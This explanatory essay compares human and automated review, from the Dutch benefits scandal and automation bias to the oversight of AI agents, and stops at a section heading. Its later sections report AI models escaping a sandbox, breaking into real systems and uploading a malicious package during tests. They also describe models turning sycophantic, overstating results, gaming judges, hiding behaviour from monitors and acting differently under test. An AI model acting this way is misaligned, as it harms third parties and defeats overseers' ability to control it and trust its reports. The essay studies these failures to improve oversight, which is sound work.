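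Staff were not told why a case had scored highly. Suppose an employee opens the file of Hana, an invented applicant, and sees a high risk score. He doesn't know whether the reason is her income, her working hours or her nationality. He asks for a year of contracts and invoices. If they are all in order, he can't tell whether they address whatever raised the score. If one signature is missing, he may think he has found the fraud that the software detected.

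One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully processing personal data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The benefits office should not have kept records of people's second nationality or used them to decide which families to investigate, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

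The model was only part of the scandal. The office also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and demanded back a full year's benefit over small mistakes. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A team that helped launch the group investigations also received the model's scores, but after several official reviews there was still too little information to determine how the model itself had affected parents.

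### Automation bias and its opposite

A reviewer who gives too much weight to a machine's answer shows automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains that people may fail to act because the software raised no alert, or may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

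Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
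| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those scans would not have seen how much experience mattered. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but they still got more than half of the 12 scans with wrong suggestions wrong. The study included only five radiologists at that level. It also had no group working without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of those 12 scans the radiologists would have graded correctly alone.

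People also reject good advice, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode the algorithm. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often jailed defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

An institution can't tell from the number of overrides whether its reviewers are doing well. If software makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong, a reviewer who overrides ten may have corrected every mistake or added ten new ones. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may make them accept fewer wrong recommendations but override more correct ones.

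### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that most research finds that people cannot provide the protection these policies promise.

Green then argues that the policies can do harm by letting a government adopt a tool it should have fixed or abandoned. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply.

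Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. Agencies would have to publish evidence that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it in practice, and then obtain public approval.

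One reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the answer, whereas the caseworker who handled Ana's wage match could phone her employer. Green cites the Allegheny County study, in which staff resisted many wrong scores, as an exception. He also accepts that better design can help, for instance by having reviewers give their own judgement before they see the software's.

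Another reply is that approving a system in advance doesn't help someone with an unusual case, who still needs a person able to change the decision. Institutions can also approve bad systems. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had cleared PxDx, although a private legal check is much weaker than the public review Green proposes.

These replies are good reasons to keep some human review, but they don't justify a rule that merely requires a person to be present. An agency could also keep its reviewers and meet Green's demand for evidence by testing them.

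### Five conditions for useful review

The failures described so far suggest that a reviewer needs time, facts the software didn't use, the authority to overturn its answer without being punished, and some choice over which cases to review.

Human review can fail when reviewers have too little time. If Cigna's doctors did spend 1.2 seconds on each claim, they could not have read even a short medical note. By contrast, Britain's benefit reviewers completed about one case a day. More time isn't always enough, as van Terheyden's first appeal shows.

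Human reviewers need facts that the software didn't have. Even by Cigna's account, its doctors worked mainly from the codes the software had already compared. With another hour, they could have repeated the comparison more carefully, but they still would have known nothing about van Terheyden's bones. The Michigan investigators who relied on averaged wages had the same problem.

Reviewers need the authority to decide both whether to record an error and what its consequences should be. Dutch officials who found a small mistake in an honest parent's file generally reclaimed the whole year's benefit, because their office believed the law required it. The country's highest administrative court supported that reading until October 2019.

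Debby Day reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years, outside the PxDx process. Nurses could approve requests, but when they wanted to refuse one, they passed it to a doctor like her. In one case a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal.

This kind of checking made her slower than many of her colleagues. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that in late 2020 her managers told her to speed up or risk losing her job. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee and denies that its policies encourage refusals, according to Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna*. One person's account can't show how common such pressure was, but a monthly count of completed cases will make a careful reviewer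 look unproductive unless the employer also measures mistakes.

Human review can fail because of how cases are chosen. Suppose an office has 10,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 5% of the applications in each group are faulty. A biased model sends staff 1,000 files from the first group and 200 from the second, chosen without regard to faults. Staff judge every file correctly.

| | First group | Second group |
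|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 500 | 500 |
| Files reviewed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Faults found | 50 | 10 |

The office now has five times as many confirmed faults from the first group and may think the model flagged it correctly. The reviewers can't see the bias in the files they receive, but they could if they chose some files themselves or received some at random, as Britain's caseworkers do with requests for benefit advances.

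Meeting all five doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a reviewer may still lack training, as the metal exchange's staff did, or judgement, as most of the bail judges did.

### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include contracts and explicit consent, but in those two cases people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Official guidance, such as the ICO's criteria, requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the result.

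The Dutch case shows the limits of this approach, since staff made all the decisions there. Dutch lawmakers had assumed that some automated risk selection fell outside the restriction, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of how public bodies use such tools. In December 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the gap by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

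In October 2024 the AP advised that Dutch agencies may, on certain conditions, use software to select cases for enquiries without a specific legal basis. According to the Tweede Kamer, one condition is that the person faces consequences only after meaningful human review. The old benefits model might not have met this condition, because it delayed payments before anyone had looked at the case.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Organisations that use them must give the people overseeing them training, authority and support. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August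 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Section 1367.01 of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, it has also required that person to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and has barred AI tools from making the refusal.

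| Condition | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | California, section 1367.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | No minimum |
| New facts | Partly, through the person's own account | Not required | Yes, from the medical history |
| Authority | Yes, according to guidance | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Choice of cases | No | No | No |

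California's rule comes closest to what van Terheyden needed, because a doctor who looks only at codes does not meet its requirement to consider the patient's history. But the rule wouldn't stop an insurer from ranking its doctors by speed, and it doesn't require anyone to look for wrongly approved claims. A regulator could check compliance by recording how long reviewers spend on each file and which documents they open, then having independent doctors review a random sample of the decisions.

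## Automated checks in the oversight of AI systems

AI developers also have more to check than their staff can read. Programmers used to read each other's code before it went into a product, paid raters scored a model's answers, and staff read samples of users' conversations. Software now does much of this work. It also monitors AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages.

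### Four checks on one task

Suppose Ines, an engineer at a hotel chain, asks an AI agent to speed up the booking page. The agent works for three hours, changes the code and writes her a summary. Four kinds of automated check might look at different parts of this work. Companies vary the details, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What still reaches a person |
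|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The new code | A pass or fail on each test, such as whether a booking goes through | Failed tests, and changes the company considers risky |
| Model judge | The summary, with written marking instructions | A score or verdict, often with reasons | Low or disputed scores, and perhaps a sample of the rest |
| Classifier | Ines's conversation with the agent | A risk score for a type of misuse, such as fraud | High-scoring conversations, unless the software simply blocks them |
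| Monitor | The agent's actions and often its written reasoning | An alert, a pause or nothing | Alerts |

Suppose the agent made the page faster by showing yesterday's prices. The work could pass all four checks, because bookings still go through, the summary correctly says the page loads in half the time, the conversation is harmless, and the agent opened no forbidden files. Ines would find the fault if she looked up a room whose price had changed that morning, and she could then write an automated test for it in a few minutes.

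### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI watches for its models acting against the company's intentions. It lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works. The other three are a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

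Responding to alerts can't reveal problems that every monitoring layer missed. OpenAI also tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents can't measure these misses well, because somebody has already caught them. The audits could measure them if they include sessions that no layer flagged.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company uses different safeguards at different stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in closed environments called sandboxes. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors the model closely. After public release, it also has to protect against misuse by customers.

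OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, which turned up faults that earlier tests had missed. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public contest it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given up at that point, so people designing tests around them would have had little reason to check for such persistence.

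OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. The user knows what she asked for, which the monitor may not. But she wants the job finished, so she may be too ready to approve it.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the company had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of outside testing found several weaknesses in the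 company's monitoring as it stood in July.

### Reading activity inside the model

Most monitors, and all human reviewers, have relied on what a model writes, including the reasoning it writes out while it works. Anthropic expects this to catch less in future because its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. More time with the transcript won't help a reviewer if the relevant reasoning isn't in it.

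One response is to translate the internal numbers into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to do this together:

1. The first copy receives a set of internal numbers and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers.
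3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, so the description has to carry much of the same information.

This process does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, although they became more informative during training. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

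People cannot get this information by reading the numbers, so a reviewer without the tool would miss these faults. A false description could also mislead a reviewer who trusts it. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, though Anthropic already runs monitors based on them.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta employees used to assess planned product changes for privacy risks and other harms. In October 2025 the company cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams and told staff that because of automation "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, said the automated process had given "more accurate and reliable compliance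 outcomes".

Under Meta's new arrangement, AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them later. People still review updates with high or novel risks before release. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on how Meta decides which updates are low-risk.

Suppose a team moves the "friends only" setting from the posting screen into a menu. The update collects no new data and shares nothing with other companies, so software might well rate it low-risk. A reviewer who has watched teenagers use the app might realise that many of them will now post publicly by mistake. But if the software rates the update low-risk, that reviewer sees it only in a later audit, when the posts may already be public.

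Protti's claim about accuracy may be right, particularly if the old reviewers were inconsistent. Meta could test it by having reviewers and software assess the same updates separately.

More is known about how Meta's wider plan to hand work to AI agents turned out. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which used internal documents, reports that Meta had considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. The company laid off about 10% of its staff in May 2026 but dropped a second round planned for November after employees rebelled and the technology fell short of expectations.

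Reuters' figures, as given in InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), are these:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Changes to Meta's internal code | Up 220% in a year |
| New or updated features that reached users | Up 36% |
| Major technical incidents and possible data leaks | Up 40% |
| Time staff spent fixing them | Up 70% |

If all four figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, while incidents per new feature hardly changed. The second comparison seems more useful, because users gain nothing from extra code that doesn't improve the product. The documents also describe AI agents taking large-scale destructive actions that a person would have been unlikely to take. None of this measures the privacy reviews, so we can't use it to judge whether the employees who lost those jobs would have caught more than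 the software does.

### The case for replacing reviewers

The volume of work is the most obvious reason to automate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and a person needs two hours to read the record of each. Reading them all would take 2,500 people working eight-hour days. Many would spend whole weeks reading about ordinary tasks, and their attention would suffer.

Without automated checks, some of this work would realistically be reviewed late or not at all. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that code changes submitted by people roughly doubled in length within a year, and that each developer produced 51% more changes. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. Meanwhile, a smaller share of changes received a timely review.

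Meta's RADAR system reviews code changes automatically. It sorts changes by who or what wrote them and excludes ineligible types. It then applies fixed rules and a risk score, has a language model read the code, and runs final automated tests. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted over 331,000. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused serious problems in live products one-fiftieth as often.

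These results are impressive at that scale, but RADAR chooses changes that look safe. Suppose that safe changes cause one incident per 100,000 and risky ones cause 50, whoever reviews them. If RADAR took all the safe changes and people took all the risky ones, RADAR's incident rate would be one-fiftieth of theirs even if its review caught no faults. The figures are therefore good evidence that RADAR can pick out changes that need little human attention, and weaker evidence that it reviews code better than people do. Identifying those changes is still very useful to an institution short of reviewers.

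Fast review matters more for AI agents than for most benefit office cases. An agent can delete a database within minutes, so a reviewer who reads the record the next morning can only help repair the damage. Automated checks are also consistent, so a developer can run the same test after every change to a model and see what got worse. Model judges vary more, but a developer can at least give them all the same instructions.

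Automation can also search harder for weaknesses than people can. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding as many ways past one of its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report them. The bounty has had hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal in October, nearly three months early. But the goal compared the two sets of findings as a whole, and the participants may have found some weaknesses that the system missed. Anthropic would need to compare the findings one by one before it could safely do without the participants.

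Once somebody has identified a fault and found a way to measure it, AI agents could help fix it by trying one remedy after another and keeping whichever scores best. They can't do this for a fault that nobody has identified, because they have no score to improve.

### How model judges differ from fixed rules

A model judge can read both Ana's letter and her wage report, so it should do much better than a fixed rule on faults that depend on context. It may also catch a bad rule, such as averaging, if its instructions let it question the rule and someone reads its objections.

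If the record is false or incomplete, a model judge needs other evidence, just as a person does, and developers can give it access to some. An investigative agent can open logs and compare them with another agent's account of its work far faster than a person can. It will have more trouble learning what a customer wanted or what two colleagues agreed over lunch, unless it can ask them.

Models can also look for faults that nobody has named. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond. If a user writes "I never asked you to email my boss", a model can recognise a problem even though nobody wrote a rule about emailing bosses. Reading many conversations may also reveal patterns that no single one shows. But users complain only about what they notice. Someone who receives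 a convincing wrong answer may say thank you, much as an overpaid claimant has no reason to appeal.

Model judges may share blind spots with the models they check, especially if both learned from similar data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them seriously wrong, and a judge misses one in five of the wrong ones, so ten get through. A second judge that makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate would reduce this to about two. But if eight of the ten rest on an outdated medical fact that both judges accept, those eight will get through no matter how many similar judges the developer adds. Shared blind spots are therefore most worrying for false records and unforeseen situations. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook could make the same mistake, but a company can also ask a pharmacist, who trained differently.

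Training can make gaming worse. Developers often use a judge's scores as rewards, adjusting the model to produce more of whatever scored well. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to confident answers, the model will tend to become more confident whether or not it is right. The claimant who split her moving bill had to learn the $1,000 threshold and decide to avoid it. In training, nobody has to plan the gaming, because the model produces a huge number of answers and the ones that happen to score well are reinforced. Training can also exploit human raters' weaknesses, but people can't score nearly as many answers.

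If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor raises an alert, the model may stop the bad behaviour or may learn to do it in ways that raise no alert. The number of alerts falls in both cases. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem and discusses how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide what they do. A developer can keep one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement, but that monitor will lose some of its independence from training if staff keep changing the model until the monitor raises no alerts.

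A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which has the same effect as gaming whether or not the model intends anything. Unlike a wage report, a model's behaviour can change because it is about to be checked, and the test then accurately records behaviour that doesn't continue in ordinary use. A human tester faces the same difficulty if the model can tell that the conversation is a test.

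OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses a limit of fixed tests, which is that a model may recognise them, and describes other methods used alongside them, including monitoring, simulated deployment and audits by testers who try to make the model misbehave. A more realistic simulation should be harder to recognise. Reviewing a random sample of real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but by the time a reviewer finds a fault, the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

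## Faults in AI work that people found and automated scores missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had found before the release and why the company went ahead.

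### An update that users liked

In training GPT-4o, OpenAI rewarded answers that scored well on a set of signals. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Suppose Jonas tells ChatGPT that he is leaving his job to put his savings into a café. ChatGPT could respond with a question about how many months of rent he could cover, or with praise for his courage. If Jonas gives the praise a thumbs-up, training on that rating will push the model towards similar answers. OpenAI believes that this new signal from user ratings, together with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

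| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Automated test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none among its release checks |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and chose to release it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI now says releasing the update was the wrong call.

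The testers noticed a fault that the scores had missed, but none of them explicitly reported it as sycophancy, and some were mainly worried about tone and style. A manager reading their comments would not have learned that the model might encourage Jonas to spend his savings. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if testers felt uneasy about most of them, their unease about this one was a weak warning.

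OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such impressions, even when the measurements look good. It has also been adding sycophancy tests to its release process, so software should be able to catch this particular fault next time.

### Code that passed its tests

Code seems easier to check than personality because a developer can run it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a fix for each problem, and an automated grader tests whether it works.

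For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 by human programmers. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and the projects had already accepted the 47 human fixes. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each fix.

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, which was considerable, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes. The following round numbers are invented but close to the study's averages.

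| | AI agent | Human programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | 60 | 100 |
| Fixes that maintainers accept | 24 | 68 |
| Acceptance relative to the human rate | 35% | 100% |

Going by the tests alone, the agent would score 60%. The maintainers' raw acceptance rate is 36 points lower, and the adjusted rate is 25 points lower. In the study itself, the average gaps were 35 and 24 points.

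Some of the fixes that maintainers rejected did not solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but maintainers accepted only slightly more of its fixes. Most of the additional fixes that passed the tests still had poor code quality.

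The tests were much more reliable when they failed a fix than when they passed one. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of the problems.

METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after getting comments. The maintainers also lacked some of the automated checks they normally use, and could have recognised old fixes from their own projects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do much better.

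The problems were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks where the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. Maintainers may object to more in a longer change, but the newer study can't show how much more.

### Work graded by hand at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each score is the share of listed requirements that the work met, and the same list would also apply to a human employee.

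In November Epoch published results for newer models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Someone choosing between them by the index would have expected work of about the same quality.

None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. There were so few tasks that choosing different ones could easily change the 17-point gap. Epoch was also judging possible replacements for its own staff, which might have made the graders strict.

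The graders' comments explain some of what the index left out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A check for a completed experiment, a set of results and a written conclusion would have passed this work.

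Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but still made a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks requiring judgement. They removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

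In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that used one of these models as a judge could therefore get high scores for work its staff would send back.

### Choosing between research proposals

Nobody can test a research proposal by running it, as a developer can test code. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could at least choose between proposals as experienced researchers do. The proposals were for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI.

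1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals in answer to each research question.
2. Four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and only where the researchers were strongly confident.

This left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have agreed 77% of the time. Each model's margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, and few models did clearly better than guessing.

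Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers, who could be wrong. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and some had misread a proposal. They had firm opinions on the final pairs, so the 77% probably overstates how often people would agree on an ordinary pair. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. Either the researchers or the model might have done better with more time.

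Fable 5 also did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models weight too heavily how closely each one answers it. A researcher may prefer a proposal that strays from the question towards something more useful.

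A much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), found a similar weakness and a partial remedy. It reports 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A small model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers.

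Like the property formula in Dakar, this small model applied experts' judgements to cases the experts had not seen. It could also copy their biases, since the scientists tended to favour ideas like their own.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

In these studies, researchers set out to examine a model's work, but at Anthropic nobody was reading the relevant records closely enough when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

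The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. These dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment Anthropic published in September.

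| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of three other incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its own records and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
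| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Another company's disclosure prompted the search, about three months after the earliest of the first three incidents. Claude did much of the searching, which covered about 141,000 test runs. The search missed the January incident because it left out a set of records. Anthropic came across those records only seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate independently.

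The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed either. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. PyPI's security software removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. This automated response was the quickest, but it did not alert Anthropic to what its model was doing.

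The incidents are poor evidence for human review itself, because people decided to look only after reading about OpenAI and then relied on software to find the right records. They are better evidence that a developer can't count on its tests to cover every situation. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the permitted area.

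Anthropic has now built such an exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. These figures come from a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how well they predict behaviour on the real internet.

### Which of these faults software could now catch

Most of these faults are easier to automate once somebody has described them.

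| Fault | What software could do now | What is harder to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Score answers to people with doubtful plans | Noticing an unwelcome trait that has no test yet |
| A fix that breaks other code | Run more tests on the affected parts | Deciding whether a working fix suits the project |
| Failed runs reported as a finding | Flag experiments with many missing answers | Working out whether the setup or the models caused them |
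| A cluttered chart | Limit the number of labels and lines | Choosing the point that readers need to see |
| An attack on a real system | Block internet access and stop suspicious actions | Thinking of the next situation to test |
| A weak research proposal | Imitate experts' ratings | Recognising a good idea that experts would dislike |

People aren't necessarily good at the things in the right-hand column. OpenAI's testers did only part of the first item, and people may be no better than models at the last. Software can also help with some of them. For example, OpenAI's models search users' replies for signs of misbehaviour.

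Better containment would have done more to prevent the break-ins than either kind of reviewer. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. Anthropic had run the tests without such safeguards to measure what the models could do.

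### When software searches further and people are misled

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. Software first picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken more than 750 people a full year.

The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Four known cases are a limited test, and checking a random sample of the records that the first stage passed over would better show what the search missed. Even so, no group of human readers could have reviewed the same records in the time available.

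A numerical test can also expose a weak result that a confident write-up might hide. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published. The agents' best result achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gain. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", so a manager who relied on the agents' reports might have thought the result was much better.

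People can be persuaded by bad answers, and their approval can then make the problem worse. Users in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o seemed to like the sycophantic version, and thumbs-up clicks had probably helped make it sycophantic. A larger trial of the same kind could have produced even stronger evidence for releasing it. The expert testers did better, perhaps because they considered whether the model met OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, not just whether they liked its answers.

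Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic reported that the model had believed this. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written.

In the later assessment, Anthropic's researchers read the original record and also ran experiments, restarting Mythos 5 from points in that record and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analyst could not have learned this from the original record alone.

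Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents but made the same mistake as the analysts on the Mythos 5 incident. They missed it because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was at risk.

Anthropic also showed the output of each of the model's actions to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. A developer could use the same method with human reviewers by giving them the evidence before the model's explanation.

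## How much human review to keep and which cases to give it

A company whose AI agents complete a million runs a month can have people read only a small share of the records. How many they need to read depends mainly on how rare the faults are and how well the company can guess where to look.

### How many reviews it takes to find a rare fault

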